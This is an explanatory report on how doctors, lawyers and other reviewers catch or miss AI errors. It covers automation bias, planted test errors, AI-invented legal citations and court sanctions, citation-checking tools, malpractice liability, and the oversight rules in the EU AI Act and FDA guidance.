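Experts can correct an AI too little, as well as too much, which is what algorithm aversion would lead them to do. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. Others saw one with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. A randomly assigned label attributed the proposal to a colleague or to an AI.

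When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

This is some evidence that labeling wrong advice as coming from an AI can make it more influential, an effect Gaube and colleagues did not find among physicians. But the added influence was small. In the harsh case, about four-fifths of the error that teachers left in place under the AI label would also have remained if the advice had been attributed to a colleague.

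The reason is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent. But they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

Doctors might find it harder to overrule a red light on a sound draft than a green light on a flawed one, because the red light is also a harsh judgment from a machine. But clinicians at Penda did not act on many justified red alerts, so the teachers' behaviour may not carry over to medicine.

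### Second readers and planted errors

A clinic can also protect independent judgement by having a different person read the draft without seeing the flag. Skitka's student pilots did no better at noticing unannounced events with a second crew member, but both crew members had the same automated monitor. Shi and colleagues' unaided raters are closer to the independent reader a clinic would want, and they corrected far more of the model's errors than raters who saw its suggestions.

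A second reader would have to read many drafts to find a few errors. In the earlier worked example with the 70% tool, 870 of 1,000 drafts had a clean result, and the first doctor missed 12 of the 15 unsafe ones among them. If a second reader caught half of those 12, she would have to read about 145 drafts for each error she found. She would find fewer errors if she tended to miss the same ones as the first doctor. As with judging first, it would make sense to reserve second readings for the messages where a mistake could do the most damage.

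An organisation could test whether any of these procedures is working by putting known mistakes into AI output and seeing whether the reviewer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues call these mistakes canaries, and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Qazi and colleagues planted errors once, for a 2025 trial, but a clinic could do it continuously.

To estimate one doctor's catch rate to within ten percentage points either way, if the rate is around 50%, a clinic would need about 96 planted errors, or nearly five months of working days at one a day. Ten doctors would together review that many in two weeks at one each per day, so the method is better suited to evaluating procedures than individual doctors.

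A clinic could also plant errors to measure how reviewers handle unsafe drafts that the tool has passed, a measurement that is still missing. If ten doctors each read one such draft a day, the clinic would have the 280 readings needed for that experiment in under six weeks. The software would have to stop every planted draft from reaching a patient, and the planted errors would have to resemble the adviser's real ones, including missing advice.

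Testing reviewers with planted errors, or canaries, can change how they review. If two of a doctor's 40 daily drafts are unsafe, planting a third raises the number of errors by half, which may keep her more alert than usual. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to rate staff. Doctors might then learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues present canaries as a proposal, and none of the experiments described here tested whether using them regularly improves review.

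### Keeping the reviewer able to review

All these procedures rely on a reviewer who could find the error if she looked. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing AI gradually removes that ability ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures.

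Their paper is about AI agents, which carry out long series of actions, and much of its evidence comes from other settings. For medical evidence, Schlicker and colleagues and Medical Economics both cite an observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI during colonoscopies. The study suggests that working with AI could weaken their skills, but it cannot rule out other causes.

Emanuel and colleagues see deskilling as a reason to rely less on doctors, but Mitchell and colleagues would redesign doctors' work instead. The American College of Physicians calls deskilling an ethical problem, because patients suffer if the AI makes a mistake that the doctor can no longer recognize. The disagreement depends partly on how often doctors will still need to correct AI. Using doctors selectively could make the problem worse, since they would see mainly the hardest cases after losing most of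 their practice on ordinary ones.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also want organisations to drop targets that reward fast approval, and to keep anyone who benefits from an output's approval from approving it. In the clinic, a doctor might answer four of her 40 daily messages from scratch, which would take a few minutes and preserve some skill. If colleagues checked a sample of those replies, the clinic would also learn how well its doctors do unaided, which it needs to know to apply Schlicker and colleagues' second standard.

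## Legal work: false citations, checking tools and lawyers' review

Lawyers' mistakes are more visible than doctors', because opponents and judges read what a lawyer files, and judges publish decisions about the false citations they find. A clinic may never learn of an error that both the doctor and the flagging tool missed. When AI drafts a legal brief, the AI is the adviser, the lawyer who signs the brief is the reviewer, and the software that checks the citations is the flagging tool.

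### Quick checks and slow ones

A brief supports its arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, drew five kinds of AI citation error from court cases on the subject:

- a case that does not exist
- a case name paired with the reference number of a different case
- a page number that does not support the statement
- a quotation whose words do not appear in the case
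- a false account of what the case decided

A lawyer can expose an invented case in seconds by searching a legal database, but she has to read a real case to learn whether it supports the sentence that cites it. If a brief cites 40 cases and each search takes 30 seconds, she can confirm in 20 minutes that they all exist. If she needs ten minutes to judge whether each case supports its sentence, checking all 40 takes almost seven hours, which may be more time than the AI saved her.

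Omissions are even harder to catch, as they are in medicine. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in legal work, Williams (2026) points out that a lawyer can find a missing authority only by redoing the research. That means searching all the case law, whereas the doctor reading the warfarin reply has only one medication list to check. One New York judge has complained that AI-generated filings ignore appellate decisions that bind the court.

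### How many false citations courts have found

The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, usually invented citations. It listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The database grew by about five decisions a day between those dates. Williams gives a higher count, more than 2,293, but does not date it.

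People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Vaquill counted four entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The median sum of money recorded in the database for lawyers' cases is $3,000.

These figures cannot show how often lawyers miss AI errors, because they include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there were. Lawyers' use of AI has also grown quickly. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share of text that a detector attributed to AI rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Lawyers could therefore be checking as carefully as before and still file many more false citations.

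### Lawyers who thought someone had checked

In the best-known early cases, lawyers trusted ChatGPT and did not check its output. Some recent decisions are more useful for judging automated flags, because the lawyer had a specialist product, a colleague's check or a firm policy to rely on.

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer with a 40-year career used CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal publisher Westlaw, to draft a brief appealing a prison sentence, then worked on the draft for six hours. The authorities the judges questioned were all real, but the brief contained three invented quotations and misrepresented two decisions. It said an earlier panel had reversed a longer sentence for a defendant's role in a crime, when that panel had upheld it. The judges removed the lawyer from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.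 They warned that the risks remain "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

Six hours of editing did not expose these errors, and a test for invented cases would not have exposed them either.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer filed a brief in January 2026 that he had revised with AI. Five days later, his opponents pointed out fictitious citations and invented quotations. He filed a correction the next day, but Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that it had removed the quotation marks and kept the false statements of law. The lawyer had at first blamed a paralegal's check, but Will held that he could not delegate the duty to verify.

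*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. In November the court fined him $2,500 but spared the firm because of those safeguards. Williams describes a similar failure in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where a lawyer filed invented material despite his firm's written policy requiring independent verification.

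A correct warning also failed to protect a lawyer named Wilkins, whose case appears in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. A law clerk reviewed his AI-drafted brief and found invented quotations, as a flagging tool is supposed to do. Wilkins told the AI, Claude, about the errors and asked it to fix them. It invented more, and he filed the new version without reviewing it. Checking the corrected brief would have taken little effort.

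Adding reviewers does not help if each one leaves the reading to someone else. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* describes a Kansas patent case, *Lexos v. Overstock*, in which two lawyers signed documents without reading them. A third read them but did not check the citations, although he had found a citation error in an earlier brief.

Opponents have a strong motive to find mistakes, but they are an unreliable independent check. They caught the errors in *Leiske*. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court found that 21 of 23 quotations from cases in a brief were invented and imposed a $10,000 sanction (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). The court refused to award the other side its legal fees. According to the ABA Journal, the other side had not alerted the court and seems to have learned of the problem only from the court's order.

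In another case, the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of legal authority in one motion, but the opponents had pointed out only one. They may have noticed others and thought them not worth mentioning, so this is weak evidence about what they could detect.

### Error rates of specialist research products

Many legal research products retrieve documents from a database, then have a language model write an answer with citations. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading products of this kind in *Hallucination-Free?*, published in 2025. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the hallucination rate they found as 17% to 33%. Williams contrasts this with an earlier study in which general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly. The two studies used different questions, so retrieval may not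 explain the whole gap.

Comparable figures for current products are scarce. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) still cites the Stanford result of about one wrong answer in six. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a general Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. They found problems in 66% of its answers, but these included failures to deal with legal nuance as well as false citations, so the figure does not show that accuracy has fallen since the Stanford tests.

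Retrieval does help with the crudest errors, such as invented cases. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models without access to a case database. Even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 at recalling or completing citations, and 20 of the 21 gave a concrete but misleading answer more than 94% of the time on the tasks that relied most on recall. A product that looks cases up should invent far fewer of them. Its remaining errors will more often be false statements about real cases, like those in *Farris*, which take a lawyer longer to find.

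### What a citation checker tests

A full check of a citation has four steps. Software can do each of them, with very different reliability.

| Test | What the tool does | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Looks up the case and confirms that its name and reference number match | Any false statement about a real case |
| Quotation | Searches the decision for the quoted words | A false paraphrase, or real words taken out of context |
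| Later treatment | Looks for later decisions that overruled or limited the case | A false statement about a case that is still good law |
| Support | Compares the statement with what the decision says | A mismatch too subtle for the model doing the comparison |

An omitted authority passes all four, because there is no citation to test.

The corrected *Leiske* brief, for example, cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 Delaware decision, for the idea that people who manage a company almost always have a financial interest aligned with the company's.

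1. **Existence:** the citation passes. The case is real, and its name matches its reference number.
2. **Quotation:** the corrected sentence has no quotation marks, so the tool has nothing to compare and raises no flag.
3. **Later treatment:** assume that no later court has overruled the case. The tool again raises no flag.
4. **Support:** the citation fails. Will found that the idea is absent from *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

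A tool that ran only the first three tests could put a green tick beside this citation. Will used it as an example of the lawyer deleting quotation marks but keeping the invented law. Without the quotation marks, a simple text search could no longer find the error, and someone had to read the case to find it.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests how well models perform the last step. It put errors into citations from court opinions and briefs and gave the altered citations to 14 configurations of leading models. Sensitivity was 93% to 100% on the easiest errors. On the hardest, where only the page number had changed, it was 37% to 61% for opinions and 52% to 83% for briefs. A wrong page of the right case often discusses the same doctrine in the same vocabulary, so it looks relevant. The *Perconti* error might be easier to detect, since the idea appears nowhere in the decision.

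Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found similar results with a benchmark made by planting errors in excerpts from real briefs. Williams reports that the automated checkers reliably found invented cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page numbers or false accounts of a decision. The most sensitive checker found 83% of the errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones, so its precision was below 50%. In a brief with ten wrong citations, a lawyer would have to examine more than 16 flags to find about eight of them. Precision would be even lower in a brief with a lower error rate than the benchmark.

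Even so, a tool that checks only whether cited cases exist could prevent many of the worst citation errors. The court decisions show that some lawyers don't look up their citations at all, and for them the tool would catch invented cases that nobody else in the firm would. For a careful lawyer it would mostly save time, and it could make her review worse if she took the tool's tick to mean that the case supported her argument.

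Software can look for omissions when the source is a fixed document. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that uses the whole transcript of sworn testimony to show reviewers what an AI summary left out and which of its claims the testimony does not support. A brief has no fixed source to check against, so a checker would have to repeat the legal research to discover that a contrary decision was missing.

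### Experiments with law students

Most experiments on AI in legal work measure speed and quality rather than how many AI errors people catch. In 2024 Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students drafting tasks and found that GPT-4 made them much faster, with small or no changes in quality. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to read. AI highlighting cut the time they took by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

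*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites these results in its literature review and reports the experiment closest to a test of flags. A default judgment is a ruling for one side because the other did not respond. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking a debt collector's request for a default judgment against more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 92 requests and found six with defects that should have blocked judgment, but the court had granted all six.

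The researchers built a tool that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links its reasons to quotations from the case file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it, after 80 minutes of training. Each group produced 204 case reviews.

| Defect that should have led the court to | Number | Caught without the tool | Caught with it | Cases without the defect accepted, without the tool | Accepted with it |
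|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the request | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Require an amendment | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

Averaged across the requirements, students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, and they took about 26% less time. The tool seems to have helped them tell real defects from false ones, rather than just made them more cautious. Counting each requirement separately, the published rates imply that students caught 67 of 89 defects without the tool and 75 with it, while their false objections fell from roughly 140 to 75.

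The gain in accuracy is well established, but the difference of eight in defects caught could be due to chance. Six of the eight came from one requirement, that the amount requested match the original complaint. The software also marked any requirement a student had not reached after ten minutes as satisfied, so students may have caught some of the extra defects because they finished on time.

On the other hand, the experiment may understate what the tool would do in court. The students had more than twice as long per case as the court's attorneys, and a checklist that the court does not normally use. Without the tool, they rejected eight of the 11 cases that should have failed, which limited how much it could improve their work.

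The students corrected most of the tool's mistakes, but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. Worledge and colleagues analyzed defects that the tool missed together with valid claims that it flagged, so their analysis does not show how the students' search for defects changed when the tool found no problem. The students also had to record a decision on every requirement, which probably made it harder to skip the ones the tool had passed.

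### Whether linked citations increase checking

Legal publishers' products give lawyers citations they can open, but no published experiment appears to have measured whether lawyers then check more or less. In *Farris*, the lawyer did not check enough. Of the 117 American entries that involve lawyers and name a tool, Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Nobody can tell whether that rate is high or low without knowing how many lawyers use each product.

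Worledge and colleagues' results suggest that links help more with finding facts than with reasoning about them. Students saved 30% to 34% of their time on four requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. They saved 18% on tracing who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning, and that saving could be due to chance. A link to a quotation in a 55-page file replaces most of the search. A link to a court decision takes the lawyer to the right document, but she still has to read it and decide whether it supports her argument. Opening links is also voluntary, and most people in the experiments on source displays did not open them.

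The study cannot separate the effect of the links from the effect of the tool's verdicts, because every student who saw one also saw the other. An experiment with legal research products could give lawyers the same answers with and without links, record which court decisions they opened, and count the false statements left in their finished work.

### Lawyers' catch rates remain unmeasured

No published study appears to have measured how many errors practising lawyers catch in AI-drafted legal work with and without a flagging tool. Worledge and colleagues made a similar comparison with law students, but the students reviewed debt collectors' filings rather than AI drafts. Williams finds that existing research on legal AI measures how often particular tools fail, but not how likely people are to catch the failures. New York's courts nonetheless let judges adopt a rule that requires lawyers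 to "carefully review" AI-assisted filings, and a lawyer's signature certifies that she has done so.

A law firm could use planted errors to fill this gap more safely than a clinic could, because it could put them in draft briefs that it never intends to file. The errors would need to include false descriptions of real cases and omissions of contrary decisions, as well as invented cases.

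## How liability and regulation affect deference to a flag

A doctor who approves an AI draft is as accountable for it as a lawyer is for a brief she signs, and a flag is evidence of what the doctor could have known. If she sends the warfarin reply despite a red light and the patient bleeds, the patient's lawyer can show a jury the warning. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions already permanently record AI findings on the images.

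Such a record would make it even harder for jurors to excuse a missed abnormality. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse an expert who missed it. Software that draws a box around the abnormality points it out before any harm occurs.

### Following or overriding a flag

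Suppose the tool flags the warfarin reply. The flag may be right, or it may be wrong because the patient stopped taking warfarin last year and nobody updated the medication list.

| | The flag is right | The flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | The patient avoids a bleed, and nobody has a reason to sue | The patient goes without a suitable painkiller, and the doctor can say she heeded a safety warning |
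| The doctor overrides it | The patient may bleed, and the record shows a warning that the doctor dismissed | The patient gets good advice, and probably nobody notices |

Overriding a flag can do a doctor serious harm if she is wrong and bring her almost no benefit if she is right. Suppose a flag recommends a scan, and missing a real problem is 20 times as bad for the patient as having a needless scan. The patient is better off without the scan if the chance that the flag is right is below about 5% (one in 21). But suppose a missed problem harms the doctor as much as the patient, through a lawsuit, while a needless scan harms her only a tenth as much. She would then order the scan unless that chance was below about 0.5%. If the chance is between 0.5% and 5%, she orders the scan to protect herself, even though the patient would be better off without it.

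This pressure also makes reviewers act on correct flags. With the 70% tool in the earlier example, a doctor who never overrode a flag would catch all 35 flagged unsafe drafts instead of 31.5. But she would also change the 95 sound drafts that the tool flagged. If she would otherwise have left those alone, she would make about 27 needless changes for each extra unsafe draft she caught.

Following a flag is legally riskier for a doctor if it leads her to an unusual treatment. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, warns that following AI advice that departs from the current standard of care can put a doctor in legal jeopardy. Ordinary people may be more forgiving. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment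 in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI advice to provide standard or nonstandard care. The legal scholars who ran it concluded that doctors who accept nonstandard advice are probably safer from lawsuits than many think. Anderson has seen almost no lawsuits over AI so far, so courts have hardly tested either view.

### What mock jurors decided

Bettelheim reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Axios, 23 November 2026) that mock jurors were harder on radiologists who had disagreed with an AI. The finding comes from an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University, which *NEJM AI* published in May 2025.

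Each participant read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing. In one case, which 652 people read, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, which 682 people read, he had missed a lung cancer and the patient had died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of each case and asked whether the radiologist had met his duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the full results:

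| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its clean results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

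When the radiologist had overridden an AI flag, the share of participants siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher in the brain-bleed case and 13.5 points higher in the cancer case than when no AI was used. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false removed this increase in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case, the same information lowered the share by only 5.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group. The evidence that disclosing error rates protects doctors therefore comes mostly from the brain-bleed case.

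Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), is that people tend to think "AI is magic" and, once they know that it makes mistakes, feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it. If he is right, a clinic should make its tool's error rates available to its doctors' lawyers. For the 70% tool, the lawyers could tell a jury that 73% of its flags were false.

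Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and argue with one another before they decide, so their verdicts could differ a good deal from those in the experiment. The radiologist was also wrong in every version, so the experiment cannot show how jurors would treat a doctor who harmed a patient by following a false flag. Bernstein worries that doctors will practise defensive medicine and order unnecessary scans, but the experiment did not measure what doctors do and so cannot test that prediction.

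### Checking twice as a legal defence

The review procedure also affects how much people blame the reviewer. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone with a bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants blamed the radiologist when he had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when he had looked twice.

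He missed the bleed in both versions, so the second look reduced the blame without helping this patient. If the first look comes before the AI's result, the doctor is judging first, which did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial. A hospital could therefore adopt this procedure for legal protection and gain little safety, although a second look would presumably catch some errors. Bernstein told the managed-care journal AJMC (2026) that each practice has to weigh the longer reading time against the lower liability.

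A written reason for overriding a flag might offer similar protection with less effort. According to MDLinx's guide for doctors, *AI and malpractice risk*, lawyers are likely to ask whether the clinician overrode the AI, why, and whether she documented her own reasoning. A doctor can write "patient confirms she stopped warfarin in March" in seconds, and she has to check the fact before she can honestly record it. A generic note such as "clinically reviewed" would not show that the doctor had checked anything.

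### Whether a clean result excuses a missed error

When the AI had missed the same abnormality as the radiologist, the mock jurors sided with the patient about as often as when no AI was involved, and the small differences could be chance. The share siding with the patient clearly fell only in the brain-bleed case, to 34%, when jurors also learned that just 1% of the AI's clean results were wrong.

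They may have given that figure too much weight. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags ten of those and ten normal scans. Half of its flags are false, and 10 of its 980 clean results, or about 1%, are wrong. Both error rates match those in the experiment, yet this AI misses half of all bleeds. A jury deciding whether the radiologist could reasonably have relied on a clean result also needs to know the tool's sensitivity.

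Courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice, so it is uncertain whether they will expect an independent check after a clean result. The closest guide may be the sanctions on lawyers who filed false citations. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, courts faulted those lawyers for failing to verify the citations, even though a tool had made the errors. A court that took the same approach to medicine would ask what a careful doctor would have checked, and would treat the clean result as only part of the answer. What counts as careful could change if the profession comes to accept less checking. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, for example, low-scoring examinations officially needed only one reader instead of two.

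Until then, a clean result gives the doctor no legal reason to read less carefully than she would without the tool. But her time is limited, and an ignored flag looks worse in court than an unflagged error. For fear of a lawsuit, she may therefore spend more time documenting her responses to false alarms and less time reviewing unflagged drafts.

### The organisation that issues the advice

A patient harmed by a bad reply could also blame the clinic that sent it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and held the airline responsible, even though another page of its website gave the correct rule.

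By the same reasoning, a clinic could not excuse the warfarin reply by blaming the software that drafted it or the software that passed it. A correct warning elsewhere on its website might not help either. The decision is a limited guide because it concerned a small sum and does not bind other courts. The decision also leaves open how a court would divide the blame between a clinic and a doctor who approved a message, since no employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer.

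Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume that the operator controls the technology. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

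Doctors' organisations want to move some of the liability for AI errors away from physicians. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients, according to *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and publish performance data. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups of healthcare providers have made a similar case to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

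If such a shield protected doctors only when they followed the tool, it would strengthen the incentive to defer. Protecting them whatever they did would make it safer to override a false flag, but would also remove a reason to check. A better rule might protect a doctor who recorded a specific check, whether or not she then followed the flag. The published performance data would also help, since error rates made the mock jurors more lenient.

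### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

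None of this applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Those products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

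The article may not cover some of the clinic's software. A medical AI tool generally counts as high-risk only if European law treats it as a device that needs an outside assessment, and a program that drafts friendly messages may not qualify. The stand-alone high-risk category covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not a private lawyer's drafting software.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias may also do too little to prevent it. Teaching did not help Skitka's student pilots notice unannounced events, and in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial, flawed advice misled physicians who had already taken a course on AI. A provider could satisfy the wording on awareness with a training page and still leave reviewers almost as likely to trust a clean result.

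### The FDA's test of independent review

American law uses the clinician's review to decide which software the FDA regulates. Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device in 2016. The exemption has four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but nonbinding guidance document issued in January:

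- The software does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion excludes AI that looks for bleeds on brain scans, so such tools remain devices. The fourth matters most for flags on written drafts. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing in plain language how the software works and how it performed in clinical studies, and by showing relevant facts about the patient and noting any missing data. The guidance's examples of exempt software include drug-interaction warnings that meet all four criteria. A footnote recommends that these warnings link directly to a trusted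 source. A flag that named warfarin and linked to the medication list and the drug's official label would fit this well because it would give the doctor something to review, unlike a coloured light alone.

The FDA's guidance also says that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing a single 2004 paper. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes the agency for still not explaining when a decision counts as time-critical.

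The warfarin flag would probably pass the test, because a sore knee is not an emergency. But the doctor has two minutes per message, and a full inbox can prevent an independent review just as an emergency can. The test depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, and the developer does not control how many messages a clinic gives each doctor.

These rules may change for generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and asked for comments. The paper does not change policy or propose new rules, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

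### Whether the rules assume too much of reviewers

Both sets of rules depend on reviewers being able to find errors when they have the time and information. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. He also argued that such policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift blame from agencies and vendors to the people who operate the algorithms. He would require agencies to present evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit their case to public review, before adopting an algorithm.

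AHRQ, the US health research agency, warns that the idea that clinicians review AI effectively and consistently is "an assumption that does not always hold true". Mitchell and colleagues argue that the work of oversight itself erodes the skill it requires.

The medical evidence supports a narrower version of Green's claim. Reviewers are good at catching some errors, such as statements the AI invented, and bad at catching others, such as omitted advice to seek urgent care. Article 14 and the FDA's test don't distinguish between these kinds of error when they address a person's ability to review AI output.

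Defenders of the rules can reply that the law makes others responsible for safety as well as the reviewer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires providers to design systems that people can oversee. The Act also requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers and deployers of AI must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, a duty that already applies, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The FDA's criteria also govern what developers build.

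This addresses the complaint about blame better than the complaint about competence. A hospital can appoint a trained doctor with full authority to reject drafts, but she may still miss most of the dangerous omissions. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance sets a minimum catch rate or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, although the FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests.

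Europe's delay leaves time to fill that gap, because the technical standards for compliance are still being written. A standard could require providers to plant errors in realistic drafts, including some the flagging tool misses, and report how many the reviewers catch. These results would be close to the evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight.
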